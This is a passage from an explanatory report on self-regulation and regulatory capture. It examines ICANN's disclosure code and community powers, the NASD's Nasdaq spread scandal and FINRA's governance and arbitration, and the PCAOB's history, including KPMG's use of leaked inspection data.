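ICANN's groups used to have different disclosure rules. Participants began to complain about the inconsistency in 2023, according to ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* (2026), and ICANN published a draft code in October 2024. Registrars and governments supported disclosure of clients. The Intellectual Property Constituency, which represents trademark owners and their lawyers, argued that forcing lawyers to name their clients would violate the clients' human rights, according to Murphy's *ICANN lawyers want to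 keep their clients secret* (2024).

The lawyers had a real difficulty, because a lawyer may owe a client confidentiality, and a company preparing a patent may not want competitors to know which policies concern it. But when someone argues for a rule in public and hides who is paying them to do so, they withhold a reason to doubt the argument.

The board settled the dispute in favor of disclosure. Under the code that ICANN (2025) adopted on September 14, 2025, people may keep a client's name secret only if they stay out of the discussion. They may still attend public meetings and read the records. Murphy (2025) notes in *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers* that this restriction also covers the open microphone at ICANN's public forums.

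Besides lawyers, the code covers trade associations, which must disclose which organizations they represent and how they are funded, and researchers, who must name the funders of related work. A participant who hides an interest can face penalties up to a ban from ICANN.

The code's main weakness is enforcement. Complaints go first to the chair of the group where the alleged violation occurred, and the chair may be a colleague or ally of the accused. ICANN's ombuds, who handles complaints of unfairness, has no power to investigate violations of the code. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a participant who names a client can still argue and vote for that client's interests.

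### The powers of 2016

Until 2016, ICANN performed its central technical functions under a contract with the US government, which could in theory have given those functions to someone else. When that contract ended, ICANN needed another check on its board, so it created the Empowered Community, which consists of the three supporting organizations, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) and the Governmental Advisory Committee.

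The Empowered Community has powers that are enforceable under California law, but using most of them takes several steps, beginning with a petition inside one of the five groups. The table draws on ICANN's published log of the Community's correspondence and on news reports.

| Power | Use as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formally appoint the 15 directors other than the president | Routine |
| Approve changes to fundamental bylaws | Yes, most recently in mid-2026, with four groups in favor and governments abstaining |
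| Reject budgets and plans | Never; nobody petitioned against the 2026–27 budget |
| Reject ordinary bylaw changes | One petition, in June 2026, which expired |
| Remove a director or recall the whole board | Never |
| Bring an independent review at ICANN's expense | No known use |

In 2025, ALAC made the first attempt to use the powers against ICANN. The bylaws required periodic outside checks of ICANN's accountability and transparency, and the latest was over a year late. ALAC petitioned to overturn the delay. The petition needed three groups in favor and no more than one against, but *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) reports that no other group supported it and the country-code organization objected.

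The objectors had a reasonable case that ICANN was stuck in a cycle of overlapping reviews and should decide which ones were useful before starting another. According to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*, the board amended the bylaws in May 2026 to pause some of these reviews while a community group worked on reform. ALAC petitioned against the amendment on June 1, and the petition had expired by June 9.

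Supporters of the system can argue that unused powers still work as a threat, since a board that expects its budget to be rejected may change it first. There is little sign of this in the latest budget, where public comments led only to changes in explanation and presentation. ICANN did separately set a ceiling on its reserve after commenters worried that it might grow too large. The powers would also go unused whether people had no reason to punish the overseer or were unable to do so.

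Independent review has had more effect when individual companies use it, as Namecheap did over .org, but it is expensive. During a dispute over money from ICANN's domain auctions, the Intellectual Property Constituency asked other groups to join its challenge and none could afford to, according to Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute*. The Empowered Community could avoid this cost because ICANN must pay for any review the Community brings, but its members would first have to agree to bring one.

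### Who has captured ICANN, if anyone has

Scholars have disagreed about ICANN since its earliest years. In *Ruling the Root* (2002), Milton Mueller argued that a coalition of trademark owners, large technology companies and leading internet engineers shaped the organization at its founding. Trademark owners gained a quick procedure for taking infringing domain names from their holders, and new top-level domains remained scarce. This resembles the pattern in Stigler's theory, in which an industry uses rules to limit supply.

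Critics of the 2011 vote make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies selling domains got the many new names they wanted. Each complaint could be right about a different period. But if power can pass from trademark owners, who wanted fewer domains, to sellers, who wanted more, neither group fully controlled ICANN.

Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte give a more favorable picture in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021). They interviewed hundreds of people involved with ICANN and found that confidence in it was fairly high on average but varied considerably. This is evidence that participants do not generally see the process as a sham. It is weaker evidence of what the public thinks, because people who think an organization is hopeless tend to stop attending its meetings, and many who stay earn their living from the domain business.

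The record looks more like a contest among several industries than capture by one. Registrars and trademark lawyers took opposite sides on disclosure, and the board refused a registry sale that the registry's owner badly wanted. This rivalry offers less protection against capture when the organized groups agree, or when ICANN makes a decision in contract talks where most of them have no vote. Ordinary users have one director out of sixteen, and the committee that speaks for them has lost both of its petitions.

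### The 2026 round

ICANN opened its next large round of applications for top-level domains on April 30, 2026. It budgeted $384 million for the program and assumed it would receive 2,000 applications. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) counted 1,615 in October, from 481 applicants. Of those applicants, 198 were in North America and only 16 were in Africa and Latin America combined.

Investors seeking large domain portfolios were the leading applicants for new generic top-level domains (gTLDs), according to CircleID's *After the Close*. The most contested name is .agent, which CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* connects to the rise of AI agents. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that the number of applications had fallen slightly to 1,610 by November and that formal objections were open, with deadlines running into March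 2027.

Approving these domains would increase ICANN's income. If 1,000 of them began operating, they would pay ICANN $25.75 million a year at the current fixed fee, about 16% of its current budget, even if no one registered a name. ICANN leaves this money out of its five-year projections, which is prudent because refusals would cost it more if its budget relied on approvals.

The new rules also ban private settlements between rivals for the same name. In the previous round, a company could apply for a popular name and accept money from a competitor to withdraw. The ban removes that reason for speculative applications, but it is likely to send more disputes to ICANN's own auctions, whose proceeds it collects. In April 2026 ICANN still held $241 million from the previous round's auctions. It keeps that money in a separate fund for grants, so its staff cannot use it to balance the operating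 budget.

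## FINRA and its predecessor

FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms, can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties and punish FINRA itself.

Congress made this arrangement possible in 1938 with a law on securities trading outside the stock exchanges. The industry organized the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, the following year. The case for self-regulation was that insiders understand the business and can react quickly, that the government needs fewer staff, and that a private body can enforce ethical standards stricter than the law. The SEC repeated these arguments in its August 1996 report on the NASD's serious failures.

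By then the NASD owned Nasdaq, the main market it regulated. The NASD had launched it in 1971, and it had become the second-largest stock market in the United States. The NASD's bylaws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. Local committees of members decided who could join, whether to charge a member with an offense, and whether that member was guilty.

### The missing price quotes

Nasdaq relied on dealers called market makers, who constantly posted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. If the gap was 25 cents, someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible gap was 12.5 cents, which would have halved the loss.

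The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, and competition among them should have kept spreads narrow. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never posted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. If every price is a multiple of a quarter, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents.

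The two finance professors compared their Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and total value on the New York and American exchanges. Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, reproduces the results. Odd eighths made up more than 40% of quotes on the exchanges but fewer than 16% on Nasdaq. When an odd eighth appeared in one of the 70 stocks, it lasted less than two minutes on average, while even eighths lasted 20 to 35 minutes. Differences in trading volume, volatility and company size could not explain most of the pattern.

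Christie and Schultz acknowledged that they had no direct proof of collusion. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, nevertheless called their study "irresponsible" and "slanderous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (May 26, 1994). *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reported that on May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

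The publicity may not have caused all of the sudden drop in spreads, though the drop looks like an admission of wrongdoing. NASD officials had met market makers on May 24 and urged them to narrow their spreads, and later research did not find the same reaction in most of the other stocks. Still, if dealers could halve a spread overnight, their costs had probably not required the wider one.

### The dispute over collusion

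Some economists doubted that so many dealers could keep up a secret arrangement. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, was skeptical that collusion on Nasdaq could be effective and last. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) offered an innocent explanation based on "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer, who only has to match the best posted price. Dealers then have little reason to post a better price, because it may win them little extra business.

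Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested the collusion theory on 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for an exchange. After the move, spreads fell much more for stocks that had lacked odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq than for the others. If those stocks had simply been expensive to trade, their spreads should have stayed wide.

Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the test with 1,044 moves and rejected the conclusion. Many of the comparison stocks already had spreads near the legal minimum, with no room to fall. Most of the remaining difference came from a few thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more. Barclay had consulted for investors suing the dealers, and Benston had earlier done paid work for the NASD, though not on this paper. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, which published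 Barclay's paper, rejected Benston's.

Benston accepted that some dealers had tried to fix prices, because investigators had the attempts on tape. SEC staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and questioned traders under oath. Dealers who narrowed a spread received angry calls, and other dealers stopped trading with some of them. One trader testified to giving in to such calls as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted".

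The SEC also made a better comparison than either economist had. It compared the dealers' Nasdaq quotes with their quotes for the same stocks on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. On Instinet, the dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. A narrower quote on Instinet did not reduce what dealers earned from the public, so they had no reason to punish one another for it. Their use of odd eighths on Instinet is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply preferred round numbers.

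The evidence shows a widespread custom that some dealers enforced by pressure, though neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an express agreement among all the dealers. How much the custom cost investors is less certain, but the NASD had a duty to investigate it regardless.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD's Trading Committee, which consisted largely of market makers, discussed the custom in June 1990 with NASD staff present. One member called it an "ethic". Two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls about it. The committee decided that a traders' association should deal with the matter, and the NASD took no action.

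In June 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD again did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported the complaining calls in 1993, the same executive wrote to colleagues, "I believe this to be true." A year later the NASD publicly denied Christie and Schultz's findings and paid for research to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist allowed the NASD to stop publication by paying $1,000.

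The NASD could be energetic when market makers wanted it to be. Market makers disliked firms that made heavy use of the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small orders at the market makers' posted prices. The NASD ran special inspections of these firms and listed a telephone number for reporting violations. In New York, a committee drawn largely from market-making firms delayed applications from firms likely to use SOES and imposed conditions that were not in the NASD's rules.

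Complaints against dealers got much less attention. A market maker must honor the price it posts, but the NASD acted only on written complaints, and even a trader who won a complaint could not get the trade. Dealers also reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late for most of 1994, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange.

The SEC concluded that market makers had "unduly influenced" the NASD's rules and discipline, and that the NASD had broken the law by failing to enforce its own rules. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings.

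Few alleged cases of capture are this well documented. Minutes and memos show what the overseer knew, the tapes show what the industry was doing, and the rules on SOES moved in the direction market makers had asked for. But industry influence was only part of the cause. The NASD also wanted Nasdaq to beat the New York exchange, and at first saw wide spreads mainly as a threat to Nasdaq's competitive position. A body that owned no market might have had less reason to protect Nasdaq's image.

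The SEC had supervised the NASD for decades, and in 1963 its staff had described similar habits among dealers, including failure to honor quotes and "hand holding" between rivals. But it opened its formal inquiry only in late 1994, after two academics had published evidence of the pattern and investors had sued. In 1996 the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

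### The reforms of 1996

The NASD had already begun to reorganize. In 1995, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman recommended that the NASD separate the market from the regulator and give the public at least half the seats on each board. The NASD created one subsidiary to regulate brokers and another to run Nasdaq, each with equal numbers of industry and non-industry directors. Most directors on the parent organization's board were from outside the industry.

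Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), a news site's account of the settlement and its later history, reports that the SEC added 14 requirements of its own. Several dealt with who controlled discipline. Committees of members lost the power to decide whether the staff could bring a case. Professional hearing officers took over running hearings, although industry members kept a majority on each panel. The NASD also had to guarantee its staff's independence in disciplinary matters, set up a substantial internal audit team and keep a time-stamped record of every order from receipt to execution. It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff.

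From January 1997, a separate SEC reform let investors' own offers to buy or sell at a set price compete with dealers' quotes. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed after the change. Two heavily traded stocks are a small sample, but the finding suggests that investors' gains after 1996 came at least partly from new competition, which a public majority on the board could not have created by itself.

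The NASD finished separating from Nasdaq in 2006. In 2007, it took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms and became FINRA.

### Who sits on FINRA's board

FINRA has 22 seats on its board. FINRA (2026) set out how people reach them in an election notice in April.

| Kind of governor | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms (500 or more registered staff) | 3 | Large firms, of which there were 156 in April 2026 |
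| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms |
| Small firms (up to 150) | 3 | Small firms, of which there were 2,847 |
| Other industry governors, from exchange floor firms, independent dealers or insurance affiliates, and fund companies | 3 | The board |
| Public governors | 11 | The board |
| FINRA's chief executive | 1 | The seat comes with the job |

Small firms outnumber large ones by about 18 to one, but large and small firms elect three governors each, so a large firm's vote carries about 18 times the weight of a small firm's. This gives small firms a voice in a body that large firms mostly pay for, while preventing them from outvoting the large firms. Unlike the chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council, these groups all belong to the industry.

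A nominating committee can propose candidates for the elected seats. Other candidates need the support of 3% of the firms in their size class, which came to five large firms or 86 small ones in 2026. Governors serve three-year terms and generally no more than two in a row.

Public governors hold 11 of the 22 seats on FINRA's board, which is exactly half, though the board is often described as having a public majority. They outnumber the industry governors by one, so the chief executive's vote could produce a tie. The bylaws allow up to 25 members, which would leave room for 14 public governors. The whole board, rather than investors, appoints the public governors from the nominating committee's recommendations, so industry governors help choose the people who are supposed to outweigh them.

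The chair also comes from the industry. Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, has chaired the board since 2025. The board reappointed Curtis as chair, and member firms then re-elected Curtis as a governor in July 2026 (FINRA, 2026).

### Fees, fines and the SEC's powers

Member firms fund FINRA, mainly through fees based on their revenue, their number of registered staff and their trading. Since firms have no competing regulator to move to, FINRA has less reason than a certification body to fear losing any one customer. But its income still depends on the industry as a whole and falls when the industry shrinks.

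Fines create the opposite temptation, because a regulator that depended on them for income would have a reason to punish too much. FINRA's financial principles keep fines out of its ordinary operating budget and out of decisions about staff pay. With its board's approval, FINRA can spend fines on capital projects, on education and training, or on rebuilding its reserves when they run low. It publishes an account of this spending each year. The separation is imperfect, because fees don't have to cover the projects that fines pay for.

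The SEC has three main ways to control FINRA. FINRA must file its rule changes, including new fees, with the SEC, and most of the substantial ones need SEC approval after public comment. A firm or broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has both industry and non-industry members, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also bring a case against FINRA for not enforcing the rules, as it did against the NASD. Before 1975, the SEC had few options short of shutting a self-regulator down.

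These controls work best when FINRA acts. The SEC sees a proposed rule because FINRA has to file it, and a harsh penalty because the person punished appeals. But nobody is likely to appeal when FINRA decides not to open an investigation. The NASD's worst failures in the early 1990s were similar failures to act.

### Misconduct, arbitration and deleted records

Three studies give some idea of how well the system protects investors. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register, BrokerCheck, to build a database of everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

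Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Egan and colleagues counted settled customer complaints as misconduct, and a firm may settle a weak complaint to save legal costs. Such settlements do not easily explain the finding about repeat offenders. That finding means the register contained useful warnings and many firms hired people in spite of them. FINRA's own economists had already found much the same in 2015, estimating that the riskiest 20% of brokers accounted for more than half of the harm to investors in their data.

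The study does not show that FINRA was too lenient because of industry influence. It does not compare FINRA's advisers with similar advisers under a government regulator, and an honest regulator may lack the staff or legal grounds to remove everyone with a bad record.

The second study, *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018), addresses influence more directly. Most customers who open a brokerage account agree to take disputes to arbitration, and FINRA runs the main forum. A computer draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names and ranks the rest. The study uses about two decades of cases with data on the original list, the arbitrator chosen and the award.

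Brokerage firms and their lawyers appear before arbitrators repeatedly, so they know which ones tend to favor the industry, while most customers only ever bring one case. Both sides can strike the same number of candidates, but firms use their strikes better. Arbitrators are paid only if the parties select them, which also gives them a reason to become more favorable to firms. Egan and colleagues estimate that the average award to customers would rise by about $60,000 if neither side had a say in the selection. About 40% of this effect comes from competition for work, which makes the whole pool of arbitrators more favorable to firms.

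The $60,000 figure depends on a model of how arbitrators would behave under rules that FINRA has not tried. But the mechanism that makes auditors lenient when clients choose them also operates here, even though the process begins with a random draw. Since 2011 customers have had one protection, the right to insist on a panel without anyone from the industry, although a public arbitrator may also want to be chosen again.

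The third study, Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob's *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), examined expungement, the process by which brokers remove complaints from their public records. It found that brokers who had previously won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Some of the deleted complaints may have been false, but as a group they would have helped investors identify riskier brokers.

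FINRA has since tightened its rules, with the SEC's approval. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with an unusually bad history set money aside in a restricted account. Since October 2023, a broker who seeks expungement outside a customer's own case has needed the unanimous agreement of three specially qualified arbitrators. FINRA selects them at random, and the broker cannot strike any. State regulators can also take part. The studies' data end before these changes, so they cannot show how well the new rules work. Customers' ordinary claims still go to arbitrators whom the two sides help choose.

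### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Many brokerage firms complain that FINRA has too much power and too little accountability. Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City, took this argument to court after FINRA accused it in 2019 of overcharging customers and misusing their assets. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued that October, while its appeal inside FINRA was pending.

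Alpine argued that FINRA exercises government power, so the Constitution requires its leaders to be government appointees. Alternatively, it argued that Congress may not give such power to a private body without adequate public control. If either argument succeeded, it could force a redesign of self-regulation far beyond this case.

FINRA began a fast-track case against Alpine in April 2023, alleging that the firm had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and had charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through this fast track until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The three judges agreed on that point but split two to one on FINRA's broader authority, as Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) explains. On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court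 declined to hear Alpine's appeal, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

The case then went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and held that FINRA is a private body "subordinate to the SEC". Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury, should be brought directly in an appeals court. Alpine had not appealed by the day after the ruling.

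The dissenting judge in 2024 was more skeptical of the SEC's role. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* summarizes the dissent's argument that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions, so FINRA acts alone until the SEC takes up an appeal. Whatever its legal merits, this is a persuasive description of how the system works. This gap in SEC oversight also let the NASD's inaction go unnoticed.

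FINRA responded to the 2024 ruling by changing its rules so that a fast-track expulsion takes effect only after SEC review. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial* notes that the change appears to protect firms but not individual brokers. The NASD's treatment of SOES firms shows that FINRA might destroy a business by mistake or out of favoritism toward its rivals, and the extra review makes this harder. But the review can also leave customers exposed to a bad firm for longer.

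Other recent changes have mostly been in the firms' favor. In July 2026 FINRA announced changes to its examinations that it said would make them more transparent and efficient. It also appears open to outside recommendations to give firms under investigation more chances to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Fairer procedure is a reasonable goal because FINRA can end careers, and none of this proves that it has become lenient.

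### Public governors or federal supervision?

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones. According to Bureaucracy Times, the board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, with one or two more seats for the industry than for the public. A 13-member board could have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, giving the industry an outright majority.

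The industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. FINRA needs the SEC to approve the new rules and release it from part of the 1996 settlement. Both requests were pending in late November.

FINRA's best argument is that it no longer owns Nasdaq, so the conflict behind the old rule is gone. It also says that professional staff now decide whom to charge, that members take no part in its independent adjudication, and that the SEC still supervises everything. A smaller board with more industry knowledge might also make better rules. These are real differences from 1996, but several of the NASD's failures had little to do with owning a market. Its committees obstructed applicants whom established dealers disliked, and it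 asked member firms to grade its examiners as part of a "customer service" program. An industry majority on the nominating committee would also give the industry more say in who became a public governor.

The NASD's improvement seems to owe more to outside pressure than to public seats on its board. Against members that also belonged to the New York exchange, the NASD brought two formal cases for failing to honor quotes in 1994 and 13 in 1995. Its cases against these firms for misreporting Nasdaq trades rose from three to 16. The board did not get its non-industry majority until 1996, so the new governors cannot explain the increase. The SEC attributed it to the NASD learning that the SEC was concerned, but the NASD was also facing lawsuits, bad publicity and the Rudman review.

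Federal supervision had existed for decades before that jump and had not prevented the failure. It became effective once outsiders had published evidence and the SEC had used subpoenas to get the tapes. Cases that the staff never opened seldom reach the SEC. Public governors could in principle fill that gap by asking about such cases, but nobody has measured how often they ask. The 1996 reforms changed the board, the staff's powers, the budget and the market's trading rules within about a year, so later results cannot show the effect of any single change.

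If the SEC grants both requests, FINRA will have an industry majority under federal supervision, as the NASD did before 1996. But professional staff will be in charge of enforcement, and FINRA will have no stock market of its own to protect.

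## Other bodies before and after their rules changed

Stockbrokers kept their self-regulator after the Nasdaq scandal of the 1990s, but accountants lost control of theirs. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after years of clean audits from Arthur Andersen. The next year, Congress gave oversight of company auditors to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and researchers have had more than twenty years to study the results. There is less evidence on palm oil certification, European approval of medical devices and American aircraft certification, but each shows what happened when one arrangement changed or visibly failed.

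### Accountants reviewing accountants

From the late 1970s, American firms that audited public companies reviewed one another's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board supervised these peer reviews, but the profession funded the board. In 2000, after investigators had found thousands of forbidden investments at PricewaterhouseCoopers, the board planned special reviews to check whether firms were obeying independence rules. The section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) that funded the board refused to pay for them.

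Around the start of 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte finished its peer review of Andersen and found the firm's quality controls adequate. Deloitte may have followed the procedure correctly, because peer reviewers generally left out audits in litigation, which are often the most important ones to review.

### What Congress changed

The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* gives the PCAOB five full-time members, appointed by the SEC. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members may not take money from audit firms, except for fixed retirement payments. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry group, stresses that the board is not a self-regulatory organization.

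Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on the companies whose accounts audit firms check. In 2026 the levy will raise $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokerage firms the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Audit firms pay only fees that cover the cost of processing their applications and annual reports. A firm that resents an inspection can't cut the PCAOB's income, and it can't switch to another inspector, because auditing a public company without PCAOB registration is illegal.

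PCAOB staff inspect audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to read, and the law expressly lets them pick audits that are in litigation. The board can fine firms, suspend them or ban them from auditing public companies.

Congress left one large conflict of interest in place by letting companies continue to choose and pay their own auditors. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, the lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and the auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting. But the firm can keep the client indefinitely, so it still has future fees to protect. In terms of the earlier worked example, the law mainly made exposure more likely and more damaging, and did much less to reduce the value of keeping the client.

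### Did audits improve?

Some foreign governments refused for years to let PCAOB inspectors in, which gave researchers a comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported weak financial controls more often. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The comparison is good, but countries that keep inspectors out may also differ in other ways that affect audits.

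In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of inspections to study their effects. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly when a company's profits differed from expectations, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This measures investors' beliefs, which could have been wrong.

The new regime also drove out weak auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies. The firms that left had been worse auditors than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive.

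Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found no sign that companies treated PCAOB reports as a useful signal of an audit firm's quality, and concluded that the market had learned more from peer reviews. A likely reason is that the law requires the PCAOB to keep the part of a report on quality-control defects secret if the firm fixes those defects within twelve months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix their systems, but an audit committee choosing between two firms never sees which one had the defects.

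On balance, inspections probably improved audits. These studies cannot show whether the limit on accountants or the levy contributed, because Congress introduced both along with the inspections.

### The leak to KPMG

An inspection resembles a back-check, and it works only if the auditor doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, found out which of its audits the inspectors would choose.

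PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB inspections supervisor, who brought confidential material, including the names of clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that an inspector still at the PCAOB kept sending information and then joined KPMG too. A third PCAOB employee allegedly leaked more inspection plans while looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff reviewed the audit files of at least seven banks again before the inspectors arrived.

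KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and admitted the facts in the SEC's order (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). In the same order, the SEC found that auditors had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had also lowered the pass mark by editing a number in a web link, and at times they passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. KPMG itself reported the leak of PCAOB data to the authorities once its lawyers learned of it.

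The criminal cases later failed. Prosecutors had treated the inspection plans as stolen property. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that after an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not property in that sense, the government conceded that its evidence fell short, and in December 2023 the court sent two of the cases back for dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that the courts also threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty. The decision concerned the scope of fraud law, and KPMG's admission stands.

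The PCAOB already had a cooling-off rule. The statute bars former members from practicing before the board for a year and allows a bar of up to a year for former staff. But a person can obey that rule and still join an audit firm the next day, knowing the inspection schedule. A one-year ban on joining any inspected firm would have left the stolen list out of date. It would also have made inspectors harder to recruit, because their skills are worth most at audit firms. A less burdensome precaution is to wait until late to choose which audits to inspect and to tell few people.

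### Political control of the PCAOB

The 2002 law let the SEC remove a PCAOB board member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck that protection down in 2010, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed under the Senate's rules for budget bills.

The SEC then used its existing powers over the PCAOB. SEC chair Paul Atkins asked PCAOB chair Erica Williams to resign, and she left in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. The board had proposed a 20% pay cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The new budget was only 3.7% below the PCAOB's expected 2025 spending, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

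That month the SEC also named four new members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of the accounting firm EY. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, a law firm's note to clients, predicts that auditors will see milder inspection results and fewer enforcement cases. Some changes since then are consistent with that prediction. The board has proposed to drop a 2024 rule that made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

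Other changes fit this pattern less clearly. In November the PCAOB reorganized its enforcement division into five specialist units, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the PCAOB promises inspections that find failings faster and enforcement aimed at misconduct that costs investors money. Its 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval, is about 12% below the 2025 figure (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Enforcement totals don't yet settle the matter, because the 2025 figures predate the new board taking office. Penalties in auditing cases that year came to $17.6 million, half the 2024 total but above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement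 Activity*.

The main changes of 2026 may amount to capture, though not obviously by industry. A government can also bend an overseer toward its own aims, which may or may not suit the companies. The changes benefit different people. Lower pay for board members has no obvious benefit for audit firms, and a smaller levy helps the public companies that pay it. Dropping the outside expert does help the largest audit firms, and the industry had objected to several of Williams's plans.

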